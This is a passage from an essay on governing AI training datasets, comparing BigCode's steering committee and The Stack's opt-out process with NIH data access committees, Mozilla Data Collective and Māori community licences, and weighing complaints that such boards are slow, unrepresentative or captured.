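### BigCode's steering committee

BigCode gave the final say to a small group. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) names the project's leaders as Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face. Working groups made ordinary decisions. If a working group could not agree, its lead tried to settle the matter, and the steering committee could break a tie as a last resort.

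By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants could join any working group, but membership required a professional research background and time to contribute. Dana Whitlock, who writes software for a clinic, would probably not have qualified, even though her code was in the dataset.

When BigCode first considered consent, it treated an open-source licence as a sign that a developer was willing to share, but it later became stricter about which licences counted. Its paper *The Stack* records that version 1.1 of the dataset dropped three copyleft licences, which require modified versions to keep the same terms. The same release extended the list of permissive licences to 193 and added 328 programming languages, so the dataset still more than doubled in size.

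Hughes and colleagues also say that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, because nobody could guarantee that a model would credit the authors. But under the dataset's terms, users must follow attribution clauses "when required", which suggests some of the licences have them.

BigCode added the opt-out because many developers had chosen their licences before code models existed. Between January and March 2023 it also consulted 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, through interviews and two workshops. They liked the lookup page, and no interviewee wanted to opt out. Of the developers who did opt out, some told BigCode they wanted to be asked first, and some said it was unfair to use their work without paying them.

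BigCode kept the opt-out system. The consultation began after The Stack was public, so it could influence how BigCode ran the dataset but not whether to publish it.

BigCode also decided to redact its training data and approve access to the labeled snippets case by case. Hughes and colleagues do not report how many applicants BigCode refused or how often the steering committee had to break a tie.

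ServiceNow and Hugging Face paid most of the costs. ServiceNow collected the code and trained SantaCoder on its own computers. Hugging Face provided the 512 chips that trained StarCoder and paid $39,000 to the workers who labeled personal information. Staff from the two companies did the work of six full-time employees. BigCode estimates that volunteers gave at least as much time, but the companies' employees made the final decisions.

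### When the project ends

For years, BigCode's list of changes to version 1 of The Stack ended at 1.2. A newer copy adds version 1.3, which removes repositories whose owners opted out before July 29, 2026. Someone who filed a request in March 2023, after the cut-off for 1.2, waited more than three years. BigCode's three-month schedule would have allowed 13 releases in that time.

Version 1.3 also removes repositories belonging to users and organisations that are no longer on GitHub. This helps people who closed their accounts without ever hearing of The Stack.

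Version 3 came from a team at Hugging Face, but the project shares people and methods with BigCode. Hugging Face lists five authors, including von Werra and Loubna Ben Allal, a member of BigCode's core team. The team thanks BigCode for its work on filters, detecting personal information and governance, and uses the same lookup page.

Version 3 changed some of BigCode's decisions. BigCode let only its stewards use the original collection behind version 1, but Hugging Face offers the unredacted version 3 corpus to the public. Version 3 also includes files without any licence, which would have failed BigCode's first test of consent. The documentation for the two version 3 datasets does not name a committee that approved these changes or one that would hear a developer's appeal.

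A dataset could outlive its project more safely if its publisher set an automatic rule at release, such as stopping downloads whenever a year passes without an update. BigCode had a plan for withdrawing an unmaintained dataset, but it left BigCode to judge when a dataset had become unmaintained. The automatic rule would have stopped downloads of version 1 in early 2024 and given the maintainers a strong reason to process the waiting requests.

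### Committees for health data

Health research has long relied on data access committees, which decide who may use sensitive records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has several for dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their traits and illnesses. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* explains that each application goes first to an official at the researcher's institution, who must approve and co-sign it, and then to the committee responsible for the dataset. Some committees serve one NIH institute, while others serve several with related interests, such as addiction, ageing and mental health.

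The committee checks whether the proposed research fits the limits on the data's use, which usually come from what participants agreed to. If participants consented only to diabetes research, the committee should turn down a study of depression, however good it is. The official's signature makes it hard for the institution to claim that it didn't know about the project.

NIH publishes each committee's approvals and refusals in *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*. Outsiders can therefore spot a committee that refuses far more requests than the others, or none at all. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, though, because researchers may not submit requests they expect to fail.

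Committees do not always treat similar requests alike. GA4GH, an international group that sets standards for sharing genetic and health data, says the committees bring together experts from several disciplines but follow different procedures. Their decisions can vary between datasets and even within one committee, and GA4GH has written common review standards to reduce this variation. Because researchers know little about how the committees work internally, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed members around the world for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*.

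### Data that a community controls

Mozilla Data Collective lets whoever contributes a dataset decide how it is released. It grew out of Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recorded speech, and launched in November 2025. In *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025), Mozilla Foundation promises that communities can set the terms of use and sell their datasets. Contributors can write their own licences and exclude certain types of downloader, according to a catalogue entry titled *Mozilla Data Collective*. By June 2026 they could also approve requests one at a time, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a system for setting prices was coming.

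The platform is a British social enterprise, "mission-locked" so that it cannot easily abandon its purpose. Mozilla Foundation says the platform charges downloaders a 5% fee and uploaders nothing.

When the uploader decides who can use a dataset, the community it came from may have no say. An association of Welsh speakers might consult its members before sharing their recordings, but a university could upload similar recordings without asking the speakers. A cooperative gives individuals more power. Mozilla Foundation's *Shifting Power Through Data Governance* describes Savvy Coop, a US company through which patients sell their insights to health businesses. The patients own the company and vote on how it operates, and each chooses which businesses to share information with.

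Māori data licences are based on the idea that some information belongs to a people collectively. The best-known is from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collects recordings of the Māori language. Under its licence, the broadcaster is the recordings' guardian, not their owner, and any benefit is meant to go back to Māori. An ordinary open licence cannot do this because it lets anyone reuse the material without asking. Jernite and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's open licences cause the same difficulty for Indigenous communities that worry about others exploiting their knowledge. The researchers' own design would let a provider use a Māori licence instead of the standard one.

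Collective control can also conflict with individual wishes. A speaker might want to withdraw a recording that the guardians consider important to the language, so a community licence still needs a rule for handling speakers' removal requests.

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Body | Who decides | What makes decisions binding | Who pays | What people in the data can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
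| BigScience, as designed | Hosts, within providers' conditions | Contracts | Each party covers its own costs | Ask a host to remove their data |
| BigScience, as built | Participants, by consensus | Access rules on Hugging Face and some agreements with providers | French public computing grant, Hugging Face, volunteers | Flag a passage, with no lasting body to act on it |
| BigCode | Working groups, then the steering committee | The dataset's terms of use | ServiceNow, Hugging Face, volunteers | Opt out; join if they are researchers |
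| NIH committees | Appointed committee | Access conditions and the institution's signature | US government | Limit future uses through their original consent |
| Mozilla Data Collective | The uploader | The uploader's licence | Mozilla Foundation and downloaders' fees | Whatever the uploader allows |

### One request before two bodies

Suppose a company wants 50,000 unredacted chats to train a filter that stops its chatbot from helping stalkers. The chats came from 400 volunteers who agreed to "research use", and anyone can already download a redacted version.

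If a university holds the chats and runs a committee like NIH's, a senior official at the company requesting them first has to sign the application. The committee then checks whether the request fits what the volunteers consented to. Training a commercial product may not count as research, and volunteers could reasonably feel misled if it did.

The committee also asks why the company needs more than the redacted version. The filter has to recognise attempts to find somebody's home, and it can learn this from chats with invented names and addresses. The company replies that it also needs to know whether the filter misses real names in unusual forms. The committee can have the university run the finished filter on the original chats and send back only the scores. It would probably allow this test but refuse to release the originals for training.

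Now suppose that the volunteers wrote in Welsh and that an association of Welsh speakers shares the chats through Mozilla Data Collective. The association could have excluded companies from the start. If it didn't, it reads the request and decides for itself. It might agree for $20,000, and the platform's 5% fee would add $1,000. The association may care a great deal about a filter that works in Welsh, which a general committee could easily overlook. But it would also earn money by agreeing, and it may have no privacy expert to suggest invented names or a test on the university's model.

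Neither body automatically represents the people whose addresses the volunteers pasted into their chats, though either could appoint a member to argue for them. In the EU, either body would also need a legal ground for sharing the original chats, and a vote in favour would not provide one.

### Are boards slow, unrepresentative or captured?

Committee review slows research down. Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021) call the current system onerous because of the time and resources it takes, and they test an automated alternative in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*. Software can quickly compare a stated purpose with recorded limits such as "no commercial use", which would leave the committee more time for unclear cases. Software cannot tell whether an applicant is lying about the purpose, and often a committee can't either.

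Ideally, BigScience's members would have settled their data governance rules before looking for data. But the supercomputer was available only for a limited period, so they had to do much of this work at the same time.

Delay also harms different people depending on the decision. Researchers have to wait if a board takes three months to approve access, but somebody's address stays online if the board takes that long to approve a removal. A board can avoid the second problem by letting one staff member suspend a file immediately and reviewing the decision later.

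The complaint that boards are unrepresentative is harder to answer. BigScience's three data-governance leads wrote most of the planning documents from which the group drew its first values, and a working group of about ten people refined them. Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the first rules tends to protect their own interests. BigScience tried to correct for this by recruiting early from outside its own networks and seeking a varied group of chairs. These efforts brought in speakers of many languages but could not reach people who didn't know they were in the data.

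No board can represent everyone named on a billion web pages, but BigCode could have reserved seats for developers who had opted out, whose views differed sharply from those of the people it consulted. It could also have invited a few developers chosen at random from the dataset, whether or not they were researchers.

When an institution both hosts a dataset and pays for its governing body, there is a risk that it will control that body's decisions. Eight of the nine authors listed on BigCode's governance card worked for ServiceNow or Hugging Face, whose employees also led the steering committee. Defenders can answer that the companies published their costs and methods, and that the dataset might not exist without their money. There seems to be no public evidence that the companies overruled other participants, but BigCode published too little about individual decisions for an outsider to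 know whether they did.

Other sources of money also create pressure. Mozilla Data Collective earns a fee when somebody pays for a dataset, so it benefits when uploaders agree to give access. NIH committees don't need such fees, but they belong to an agency that wants researchers to use the data it helped collect.

A public log of decisions would make all three complaints easier to check. *What does community-driven data governance look like?* (2024) criticises the Source.Plus dataset for offering policies but no such log. The log it proposes would show how many cases are open, how the others ended and how long they took. People could also use it to follow their own requests. If the log also marked requests from the host's staff, outsiders could see whether these succeed more often than others. The log should leave out the names of people who ask for removals.
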